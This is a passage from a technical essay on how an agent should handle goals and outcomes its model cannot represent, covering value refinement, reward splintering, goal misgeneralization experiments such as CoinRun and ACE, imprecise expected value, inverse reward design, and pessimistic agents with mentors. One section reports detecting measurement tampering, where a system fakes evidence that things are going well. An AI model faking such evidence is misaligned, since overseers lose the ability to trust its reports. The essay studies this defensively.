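If an agent has probabilities for its later values, it can also work out whether to learn more before it chooses. The basic result is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, after Frank Ramsey had proved a special case about four decades earlier. It states that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. With $a$ for an act and $e$ for a piece of evidence,

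$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid e]\Big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The proof is that whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without seeing it, so the best act given the evidence is at least as good as that one. Averaging over all possible evidence preserves the inequality.

Suppose the agent could learn, with no loss of score, whether it will value the unknown outcome of L at 0.9 or at 0. If the value is 0.9, L scores 0.83 and the agent chooses it. If the value is 0, L scores only 0.56, so the agent chooses K, which scores 0.60. The expected score is then 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6575, compared with 0.6275 for choosing L straight away. The information raises the expected score by 0.03, so the agent should run a preliminary study if doing so lowers the score by no more than that.

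London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions for Good's theorem. Gathering the evidence must not use up anything the agent values, the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states that their outcomes depend on, and the agent must plan consistently over time and have well-behaved prior probabilities. The theorem can fail when other people react to the agent becoming better informed. It also assumes a fixed utility function, so it covers the study of plan L only if the study reveals what the outcome is worth by the agent's existing standard, without changing that standard.

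London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for an agent that is unsure of its own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and at first they see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The first option therefore covered different ways of splitting the orange, some better than others, including one that suits them both.

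In the formal model, the agent takes its best current act $A$ and divides it into two more specific acts, which it expects to value at $u_1$ and $u_2$. Let $q$ be the probability it will then give to the first version, assuming that it does $A$. The theorem makes two main assumptions. The *Refinement Reflection Principle* requires the current value of the act to equal its expected value after reflection:

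$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[\,q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\,]$$

The agent must also think it possible that $u_1$ and $u_2$ will differ. Reflecting before acting has strictly positive expected value if both assumptions hold, each version has some chance of being chosen, and reflection is free. This is because the larger of two different numbers is greater than their average.

For example, the familiar plan K might turn out to have two versions, one worth 0.80 and the other 0.40, with $q = 1/2$. The average is still 0.60, but the agent can now choose the better version and get 0.80.

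If each round of reflection causes the same loss and brings a smaller gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next round's expected gain is less than the loss. With a loss of 0.03 per round and expected gains of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, it should reflect twice, for a net gain of 0.09.

Further theorems cover conflicts of values and conflicts between people. An agent torn between honesty and compassion may find a version of an act that does better on both, as long as the agent gives some probability to a range of results in which this happens. In a simple two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if one player refines an act, the expected combined welfare at the best equilibrium rises. London and Mohseni state this result for payoff changes that are not perfectly opposed, but their proof also assumes that the changes don't tend to move in opposite directions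 and that the two refined versions are statistically interchangeable beforehand. In a symmetric bargaining problem, both sides gain on average if they might care about different parts of what they are dividing. If each wants only the part that the other doesn't, both payoffs double.

Plan L gains from this only if the agent can choose between the refined versions of the unrepresentable outcome. Suppose one version is worth 0.9 and the other is worth 0. If the agent could choose between them after learning the difference, $u$ would be 0.9 and L would score 0.83. If chance decides which version the agent gets, $u$ stays at 0.225.

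The theorem also assumes that the values reached by reflection are correct. Suppose both versions of K are really worth 0.60, but reflection adds 0.2 to the agent's estimate of one and subtracts 0.2 from its estimate of the other. The average is still 0.60, so the Refinement Reflection Principle holds. The agent now believes it has found an option worth 0.80, although reflection has gained it nothing.

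London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise statement of the agent's existing commitments, and set aside transformative changes of preference. They compare their agent with an ideal one that has already considered every distinction and has a value for each. Reflection brings the agent closer to that complete set of values. When an old goal concept has two natural successors that disagree, there may be two such sets, and the agent cannot use the theorem to choose between them.

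## Extending the goal concept and noticing where it splits

The old concept of temperature has at least two modern successors. Physicists define temperature by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, but people also care about how hot a day feels. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong calls both direct descendants of the old concept, and says that a concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Since about 2020 he has worked on *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow setting to a wider one. An agent that could do this would keep its goal when there was one natural way to extend it, and would notice when there were several.

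Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use death as an example in *Concept Extrapolation*. Doctors used to define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Now a patient's heart can stop during a transplant and the patient can be out of bed the next day. A police robot with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues think that all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, so any of them can split when those features stop occurring together.

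*Technical model refinement formalism* explains that the programme deals directly with the move from one imperfect model to another. The agent needs a definition of death that covers the situations it is about to meet, rather than every possible universe, and a way to extend that definition again later.

### Red cubes and blue eggs

Let $R$ be a reward on the old model. As in the gas example, $q$ sends each new environment in $E^*_0$ to the old environment it corresponds to. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new features that agrees with the old reward wherever the old one applied:

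$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

This is close to Constantin's condition that a new goal should agree with the old one about familiar outcomes.

The standard example, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a factory that handles two kinds of object. One kind is a smooth red cube that stays dark at night. The other is a furred blue egg that glows. An agent's old model records only colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. Its new model adds shape and glow. Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the reward, but so is counting smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow. In fact, any weighted sum

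$$\alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta = 1$$

gives every red cube 1 and every blue egg 0.

As long as the factory contains nothing else, these rewards never disagree, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. New features needn't cause trouble in themselves. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish-purple, "red or reddish-purple" picks out the same objects as before. The trouble starts when a red cube with fur arrives:

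| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth red cube, dark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furred blue egg, glowing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furred red cube, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In general, the furred cube is worth $1 - \beta$. The weights can be negative or greater than 1, so a reward that agrees with the old one can assign the new object any value.

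The old reward was for red objects, but whoever wrote it may have used colour as a convenient label for a kind of object, just as doctors used the heartbeat. So the furred cube may not count, even though it is red.

One odd cube among a billion normal ones hardly changes the total, but the choice of refactoring matters more when the agent can make new objects. If furred red cubes are easier to make than smooth ones, the agent will fill the factory with them or ignore them, depending on which refactoring it uses. *Value generalisation theory of change* predicts that any system that optimises a goal will search for such edge cases.

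### Why agreement isn't enough

Now suppose the new object is an ordinary smooth red cube. "Count the red objects" and "count the red objects except this one" both match the old reward in every old situation, but they give different counts once the new cube is included. The philosopher Nelson Goodman built a puzzle about induction in the same way, defining "grue" so that it fits every emerald examined so far but implies that emeralds examined later will be blue. If every refactoring counted, any change would make the reward ambiguous, even running the training environment for a few more seconds.

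The formalism therefore uses only *natural refactorings*, which agree closely enough with the old reward and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. A new model *splinters* a reward if two natural refactorings of it disagree by more than some tolerance. Simplicity and disagreement are both matters of degree, so splintering is too.

This excludes the reward with an arbitrary exception, but it makes the test depend on which features the agent has. "Temperature" and "difference from standard temperature" carry the same information, yet a rule that is short in one may be longer in the other. A sceptic could choose features that make the grue-like rule the shorter one.

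The simplicity requirement can also rule out the right goal. One commenter on the example imagined that the factory's manager keeps a red cube and a blue egg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two alone, but "sort every object except those two" looks just like the exceptions the requirement is meant to exclude. The robot would need to know about visitors and display cases to see why this exception is reasonable.

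When several extensions remain, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests choosing between them by people's preferences about how their values should develop, such as consistency, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. If these preferences also conflict, the agent should accept that there is nothing more to learn and use a conservative mixture of the extensions. This seems sensible, but the concepts in those preferences may also splinter.

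An agent can revise the concepts in its beliefs more easily than those in its goals. *Value generalisation 2* points out that an agent can test an empirical concept against the world and drop it if it stops being useful. A system that predicts the world atom by atom may not need the concept of a human. But if its goal was to help humans, it can't drop the concept from that goal so easily, and no observation will show it which replacement is correct.

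### Going back to the training situation

An agent that extends its goal one step at a time can miss an ambiguity in the original goal. Suppose it sees only colour, and learns its reward in a warehouse where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. It moves into the wider world, where colour and shape vary independently. It still sees only colour, so the one natural extension is to count red objects. By the time it learns to see shape, it has been counting red eggs as well as red cubes, so its latest goal is clearly about colour, and it goes on counting red objects.

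If the agent compares its final model with the warehouse instead, it finds two natural ways to extend its goal, because the original examples fit "red" and "cube" equally well. Its goal came to be about colour only because of the order in which it happened to acquire its senses. If it had learned to see shape before leaving the warehouse, it would have noticed the choice between the two when it left.

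Natural refactoring isn't transitive, meaning that two natural steps in a row don't always make one natural step. The programme therefore has the agent look for splintering relative to the training situation each time, rather than relative to its latest extension.

The comparison can also reveal ambiguities in features that nobody knew about during training. For example, the cubes in the warehouse all contained palladium and the eggs all contained vanadium, but neither the agent nor its trainer could see inside them. If the agent later learns to detect metals and finds many red cubes that contain vanadium, it can look back at the training situation and see that its reward might have been about the metal.

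### Penalising departures from the background

An agent can't learn from training examples whether a feature matters if that feature never varies. Suppose a designer trains an agent on examples of happy and sad people and then asks it to produce happiness. None of the examples included robots, so they don't rule out replacing everybody with cheerful robots. Similarly, if a car learns from airport trips in which the passenger always survived and the taxi was always yellow, it can't tell which of these matters more.

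Armstrong's proposed remedy is to penalise situations that would have been unusual in training. Let $Q(e)$ be the probability that the training model gives to situation $e$. Its logarithm is slightly negative for ordinary situations and very negative for strange ones. His suggested reward is

$$(\max R - R(e)) \cdot \log Q(e)$$

The penalty currently vanishes wherever $R$ reaches its maximum, however strange the situation. Suppose a world of robots gets the maximum reward of 1 and has a probability of $2^{-50}$, while a world of mostly happy people gets 0.9 and has a probability of $2^{-3}$. With logarithms to base 2, the robot world scores 0 × (−50) = 0 and the human world scores 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the robot world ranks higher. Adding a multiple of the log probability to the reward works better. With a multiplier of 0.01, the human world scores 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87 and the robot world scores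 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Armstrong expects such a reward to be far too restrictive on its own. For example, if the date is one of the features, every situation after training counts as unusual. He suggests adding examples that show which differences matter, such as robots labelled as failures, and allowing chosen features to vary without a penalty. A medical system might learn from healthy people that good digestion goes with normal brain activity. Its designers could tell it that one can occur without the other and that it should protect the brain.

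The penalty, like the utility, is undefined for an *unrepresentable outcome*, because the training model assigns no probability to features it doesn't have. The agent must either ignore those features, which removes the protection, or assign them a fixed low probability, which is another default.

### Estimating values in a new dimension

The philosopher Toby Ord's classification of generalisations shows how the furred cube differs from ordinary unfamiliar cases. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers someone who knows the value of a function at certain points and wants to estimate it at a new one. There are three cases:

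- **Interpolation**: the new point is in the *convex hull* of the known points, meaning that it is a weighted average of them.
- **Extrapolation**: it is outside the convex hull but in the *affine hull*, which also allows negative weights as long as they add up to 1.
- **Hyperpolation**: it is outside both.

With two known points, the convex hull is the line segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line. Each object in the factory is a point whose coordinates are how red, smooth, cubic and dark it is. A normal red cube is at (1, 1, 1, 1) and a blue egg is at (0, 0, 0, 0). Valuing an object halfway between them in every respect requires interpolation, while valuing one that is redder, smoother, more cubic and darker than any cube so far requires extrapolation. The furred red cube, at (1, 0, 1, 1), is not on the line, so valuing it requires hyperpolation.

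The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation matters less than it may seem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that as the number of dimensions grows, a new point's chance of falling inside the convex hull of the examples goes to zero unless the number of examples grows exponentially. Learning systems that work well on new images are therefore almost never interpolating in this sense.

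Hyperpolation is possible because the known values sometimes fit a simple larger pattern. Suppose someone knows a function only along the line $y = 1$, where it equals $\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$, a hyperbola. They could extend it by assuming that $y$ makes no difference, which gives a value of 1 at $x = 0$, $y = 3$. They could also treat the curve as a slice through the cone $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, which gives 3 at the same point. Both extensions match every known value. Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler than its slice, much as someone who sees a hyperbolic patch of lamplight on a wall can work out the cone of light that produced it. He accepts that the problem has no uniquely correct solution.

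Scoring an outcome the agent can't represent requires a broader kind of hyperpolation, in which the new dimension wasn't part of the original space. Ord notes that this works on real data only if the missing variable was constant throughout the data. Otherwise, that variable may have caused some of the variation that the agent attributed to the variables it knew.

Once the agent has learned about the new variable, it has a well-defined estimation problem, though the data may not settle the answer. While it is still choosing a plan, it knows neither what the variable is nor what value the plan would give it, though it can sometimes suspect that a dimension is missing. In another of Ord's examples, the curve $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$ contains an unexplained constant, and the formula becomes simpler if 400 is the square of a second coordinate. Physical laws may contain clues of this kind, but goals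 probably do so less often, because a list of good and bad outcomes rarely has such a regular form. The agent may then have no better option than to assume that the new variable makes no difference, as Innes and Lascarides' agent does with a new factor until it has evidence.

### Experiments with coins, birds and tampering

Most experiments on concept extrapolation test whether a system can separate two goals that were indistinguishable in training. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still played competently but tended to run to the end and miss the coin. They did this less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed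 coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a method they call ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Their agent first learned on levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, saving images of the first 50 steps of each, and received no reward there. By comparing these images with the training data, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an image typical of each and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the coin reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels:

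| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights, learns nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it 55.50% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the standard agent improves by 3.63 percentage points and ACE with the human choice by 16.20. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also turns back for a coin it has passed, but it still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Averaging the two rewards worked fairly well because an agent can get the coin and then go on to the end of the level. If the two rewards had required opposite actions, averaging them would have been less useful.

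*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* offers a simpler test, using pictures of faces with a word written on them. In the labelled data, smiling faces have "HAPPY" written on them and the others have "SAD". The unlabelled data includes pictures where the face and the word conflict. A method must produce one classifier for expressions and one for words, each more than 90% accurate. Methods that need fewer conflicting pictures do better.

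The later version of the method, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), trains several classifiers together to all give the right answer on the labelled data. It then finds the unlabelled examples from the new setting on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. It leaves the other new examples alone, because two concepts such as "bird" and "background" often agree.

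ACE requires the user to set a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the proportion of new examples on which the concepts disagree. With a bound of 10%, ACE beat the other methods, on average over six image and text datasets, when the true rate was also 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more but poorly below that, because the bound required more disagreements than there were. Another method, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), pushes its classifiers to be statistically independent and did best at a mix rate of 50%.

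Another test used pictures of birds on land and water, where the background usually but not always matches the kind of bird. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Kind of bird | Background | Kind of bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| *Diversify and Disambiguate* | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

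ACE learned a good classifier for the background even though the training labels gave only the kind of bird. However, Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which classifier stood for which concept. The figures therefore show that the right concept is among the candidates, but not how to pick it out without those labels.

Daniels and colleagues also tried to detect measurement tampering, where a system fakes the evidence that things are going well. About 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the untrusted data were fakes. ACE distinguished real successes from fake ones better than *Diversify and Disambiguate* did, but a method that looks for traces of tampering did best. They warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, since disagreement alone doesn't identify the distinction people care about.

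*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead assumes that the agent receives a reliable reward on the levels that distinguish the goals, once training finds them. No one needs to know in advance which levels these are. De Blanc's agent has no reliable reward of this kind.

None of these experiments changes the ontology of the inputs. The CoinRun agent receives the same kind of image before and after the coin moves, and the bird classifiers receive the same kind of photograph. One researcher illustrated the distinction with a classifier that learns from black cats and white dogs, and so sorts animals by colour. When it fails on a white cat, its data has changed but its model hasn't. Someone asked why the distinction matters if the same remedies help in both cases. The researcher answered that prevention differs, because a designer would watch the environment to prevent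 problems from changed data, and control the system's own updates to prevent problems from a changed model.

The experiments do resemble a change of model in one respect. They replace a classifier that sorted photographs by a blend of bird and background with two that separate these features, which is a bit like a *refinement*. But both features were already visible in the photographs. Nobody has yet shown ACE extending a goal to a variable that its inputs didn't contain.

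### Can a method guarantee a safe extension?

A group of AI safety researchers has argued that any method with a strict guarantee of extending concepts correctly would be suspiciously powerful. They consider a system that predicts the results of plans, and a *reporter* that answers a yes-or-no question about each prediction, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People can answer the question perfectly in a set of easy cases. From these, a method has to find a reporter with two properties:

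- **Conservative**: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may do the reverse.
- **Helpful**: it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

This requirement is stronger than it seems. One new case is enough to meet it, but every new "yes" is certain to be right, so the researchers can add that case to the easy set and run the method again on the larger set. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever either of two conservative reporters does is also conservative. If training can always produce a predictor with the information the next reporter needs, the process can stop only when no true "yes" cases remain. A few easy examples would then have led to a correct answer in every case. The researchers haven't proved that the process gets that far, and they present the argument as a step towards an impossibility result.

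They find this hard to believe because extending a concept depends on what people want it for. Suppose a surgical plan turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs are in perfect order, but its body can no longer use any food on Earth, so it starves. Doing the same to a diamond does no harm. A method that extended "healthy" and "diamond" correctly would have to treat the two cases differently, but the easy examples might not contain the information it needs to do so. The researchers ask where the method would get this information.

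One commenter replied that the puzzling conclusion comes from assuming that every case has a true answer, even cases where people would have to decide what they meant. Whether those cases have true answers is most of what anyone wanted to know. Another pointed out that the set of cases seems to change during the argument. At first it contains only cases where the question has a clear answer, but the conclusion is about cases where the question itself has become unclear.

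Other respondents accepted that the process might stop early. It could cover everything that follows from the examples under weak assumptions and return "ambiguous" elsewhere. A planner could then choose a future where the diamond is clearly safe, without settling whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt is the same one. The researchers answered that even deciding where to stop requires knowledge of people's values. For example, rotating a dog and mirroring it are both simple geometric changes, but only mirroring kills it.

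The commenters seem right that the argument doesn't rule out a useful reporter with limited coverage. But it does show that examples alone can't provide a strict guarantee. The grue-like rewards show this too, since they fit every example and go wrong on the next one. A guarantee needs further assumptions about which concepts are natural or what people value, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions. A weaker guarantee also becomes less reliable over repeated rounds. If each round has an independent 99% chance of producing no false "yes", the chance that 100 rounds produce none is only about 37%.

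A planner that considers only futures with a clear answer will always choose K over L, just like an agent that drops unscored plans.

### What an agent can detect in advance

Splintering is a relation between two models, and an agent choosing a plan has only one of them. It can still check whether its existing features leave its goal ambiguous. It could train several versions of the goal on the original examples, as ACE does, and apply each to the predicted outcomes of its plans. If the versions disagree about an outcome, the agent has found an ambiguity before carrying out the plan. The warehouse agent could then discover that it doesn't know how to value a red egg, but only if its model can represent one.

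The agent can also check whether a plan would separate features that have always gone together. Before the first heart transplant, a doctor who knew that death involved a stopped heart and a decaying brain could have seen that the operation would separate the two. The agent can make this check with its existing concepts. It needs only a record of which features vary together and a prediction of whether the plan will change that.

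Warning signs may also appear while the plan is under way. One researcher suggested that people tend to feel surprised and confused when their model of the world is changing, and torn when their values are splintering. An agent could likewise monitor its prediction errors and the disagreement among its candidate goals, and stop to ask for help when either increases. Another researcher thought such measures would prevent many failures but warned against expecting them to prevent all of them.

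They are least reliable when a description leaves out the feature that matters. *Value generalisation 2* describes a test based on the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to refute Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. The prompt told Anthropic's model Claude 5 Fable only that the chicken was small, pale and a bit stupid, and called it a "fellow". The model recognised the story but still concluded that the creature was human. The wording was deliberately misleading, so the test is weak evidence about the model's abilities in general. The mistake is understandable, though, because nothing in the description conflicted with "human" and so there was no obvious sign that anything was missing.

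An agent considering plan L may be in the same position. All the versions of its goal use the features of its current model, so if the unrepresentable outcome depends on some other feature, every version leaves that feature out. They may all agree that $u$ is 0.8, but this would show only that the goal is unambiguous in the features the agent already has. The agent can keep its original training examples to compare with the new model when it arrives, but by then it will already have chosen L.

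## Acting cautiously when an outcome's value is not settled

Suppose an agent has thought about plan L for as long as seems sensible, and can conclude only that $u$, the value of the unrepresentable outcome, is between 0 and 0.9. L then scores between 0.56 and 0.83, while the familiar plan K scores 0.60. The agent still has to choose, so it needs a rule that doesn't require a single value for $u$. It could decline to rank the plans, assume the worst, stay close to what people normally do, or ask somebody.

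### Keeping the whole range

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should act when they can't foresee most of the consequences, set out *unawareness-inclusive expected value* in 2025. On this approach, the value of a plan is a set of numbers. The agent lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds a catch-all. It represents each of these by several *fine-grainings*, which are rough sketches of the worlds it might cover, and gives every sketch a precise value. It then considers all the probability distributions over the sketches that its evidence allows. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of these distributions and $V(w)$ is the value of sketch $w$, then

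$$\text{UEV}(p) = \Big\{ \sum_w P(w \mid p)\,V(w) \;:\; P \in \mathcal{P} \Big\}$$

One plan is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. If neither plan does, and their expected values differ under at least one distribution, the plans are *incomparable*.

Two sketches of plan L's unrepresentable outcome are enough, one worth 0.9 and one worth 0. L beats K if the good sketch is more than about 15% likely. If the evidence allows any probability from 0 to 1, K and L are incomparable.

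K and L are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, raising K from 0.60 to 0.61 would make it the better plan. But they would still be incomparable, because 0.61 is also within L's range of 0.56 to 0.83. Two plans can also have overlapping ranges and be comparable. A version of L whose known outcomes are worth 0.81 instead of 0.80 scores between 0.567 and 0.837, and it beats the original under every distribution because both versions contain the same unknown.

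The rule isn't especially cautious, since it allows the agent to choose either K or L. DiGiovanni also doesn't treat doing nothing as a safe default. If doing nothing scores 0.58, K is better than doing nothing but L isn't, because L might score only 0.56. Even so, K isn't better than L.

An agent that follows the rule one step at a time can also end up with a sure loss. It may swap K, which scores 0.60, for L because neither is better, and then swap L for a plan that scores 0.57 for the same reason. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which plans it has already given up.

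### Can the agent narrow the range?

DiGiovanni argues that the range is usually very wide because so little constrains the catch-all. An agent that discovers a new hypothesis should revise its opinion of those it hasn't discovered. To do this properly, it would need to know how likely it was to think of the new hypothesis, given each thing the catch-all might contain, and he sees no good way to estimate this. The hypotheses people think of are also a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting, whom they talk to and what they happen to read. Nobody knows which way these biases point overall.

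DiGiovanni argues that even if the catch-all affected every plan equally, and so cancelled out, the next discovery would upset that balance. If the agent learns of a new danger in L, it has some reason to expect more dangers of that kind and perhaps some reason to expect fewer, and it would be a coincidence if these reasons were exactly equal. Splitting the unknown into finer categories doesn't help much, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features, and each category needs its own catch-all.

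The past might offer some guidance. Brian Tomasik, another writer on altruism, suggested that promoting peace and reflection would have been among the best things an altruist could do in 1800. DiGiovanni considers this weak evidence about the far future, which may depend on different mechanisms. Weak evidence also rarely makes incomparable plans comparable. If good news about similar research raised both ends of the range for $u$ by 0.05, to 0.05 and 0.95, the range would still include values on both sides of 0.133, where L overtakes K.

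These arguments concern an action's total effect on everyone, including people in the distant future. *Cluelessness*, a 2026 restatement of the case, concludes that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on those grounds, but people may have other reasons for acting. DiGiovanni accepts that estimates can be precise enough in smaller problems. An agent that wants to cure one disease, and knows how 20 similar projects turned out, may therefore narrow the range for $u$. An agent that wants the best possible long-run future has much less evidence to use.

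*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse a model has to be before its user should stop trusting a best guess. In the choice between K and L, L wins under every evaluation if the agent thinks $u$ is at least 0.15, but the plans are incomparable if it thinks $u$ is at least 0.10. When the evidence doesn't favour either bound, using a range only moves the arbitrary choice from the value to the end of the range. That is still an improvement when the bound is far from 0.133, because its exact position then makes no difference. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the far future.

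Another response is to set aside the consequences nobody can weigh and decide by the rest. For K and L, this amounts to the default of ignoring the unknown outcome and renormalising, which favours L however likely that outcome is. DiGiovanni objects that there seems to be no principled way to sort consequences into those we can weigh and those we can't.

An agent could also use Awareness Reflection to turn the range into a single number, by averaging over the values its more aware self might assign. It would need a probability for each value, and DiGiovanni argues that it often has no grounds for precise probabilities.

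*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays, and that the judges saw some promise in the winning entries but did not change their minds significantly. This is weak evidence about who is right, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

### Assuming the worst

A worst-case rule always gives an answer. It scores each plan by the lowest value the agent considers possible, so L scores 0.56 and the agent chooses K. The top of the range has no effect, so the agent would still choose K if $u$ might be 100.

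*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of this kind to protect robots from gaps in their instructions. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

Their remedy treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and interprets it in the context of the environment she had in mind. Each reward function is a list of weights on features of the robot's path. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what she wants, and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a path $\xi$ that the robot takes in training when it follows $\tilde{w}$. The robot assumes that

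$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(b\;\mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

where $b$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, she probably wrote something that leads to good behaviour in training. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which $w^*$ she is likely to have. Because the training environment contained no lava, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and what Alice wrote is no evidence about it. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights and takes the path that does best under the worst of them:

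$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Some of the sampled weights penalise lava, so the robot goes round it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, or two sensors that agreed in training and disagreed about lava. In the harder versions, it had only 50 numerical readings for each square, with no feature for lava, and Alice's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and targets. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

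The cautious robot crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It avoided lava reliably in the easy versions of the task and when Alice's reward used the raw readings. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

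A drawback of the method is that the agent's choice can depend on which plan it uses as a reference point. Suppose each value of $u$ represents a different utility function the designer might have meant, and the agent measures every plan relative to K. K then scores 0 whatever $u$ is, and L scores −0.04 at worst, so the agent chooses K. If it measures every plan relative to L instead, L scores 0 and K scores −0.23 at worst, so the agent chooses L.

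Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Using the robot's starting state makes it stay put when it has little idea what to do. Using the average features from training worked best, which they think is because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also note that a worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold.

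### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the worst-case rule to uncertainty about the world rather than about the goal. Their agent has a large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of the selected models. With $\beta$ at 0.95, it ignores only the least likely models, whose combined probability is less than 5%.

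Always assuming the worst can stop an agent from trying anything. Gaskett found in 2003 experiments that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, such as a person, who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands control to the mentor if the result beats its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

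They prove that the agent probably won't be the first to cause any given kind of event. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. With a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's starting probability for the true world model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the relative probability of a "doom" model, which agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

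The proof relies on no observation counting against the doom model before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps this model in its set. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor. $\beta$ may have to be very high. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99995. A long period under the mentor's control can raise the probability of the true model, but it leaves $c_E$ unchanged, because the doom model and the true model make the same predictions until $E$ happens.

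This is a promising way to deal with unrepresentable outcomes because nobody has to describe the event in advance. The agent would avoid L because one of its models predicts zero reward after L's first surprise. If the mentor chose L and things went well, that would refute the model. However, the theorem also covers good events, such as the first cure for a disease.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and consults the mentor less and less. It can also do better. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

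### Staying close to what people do

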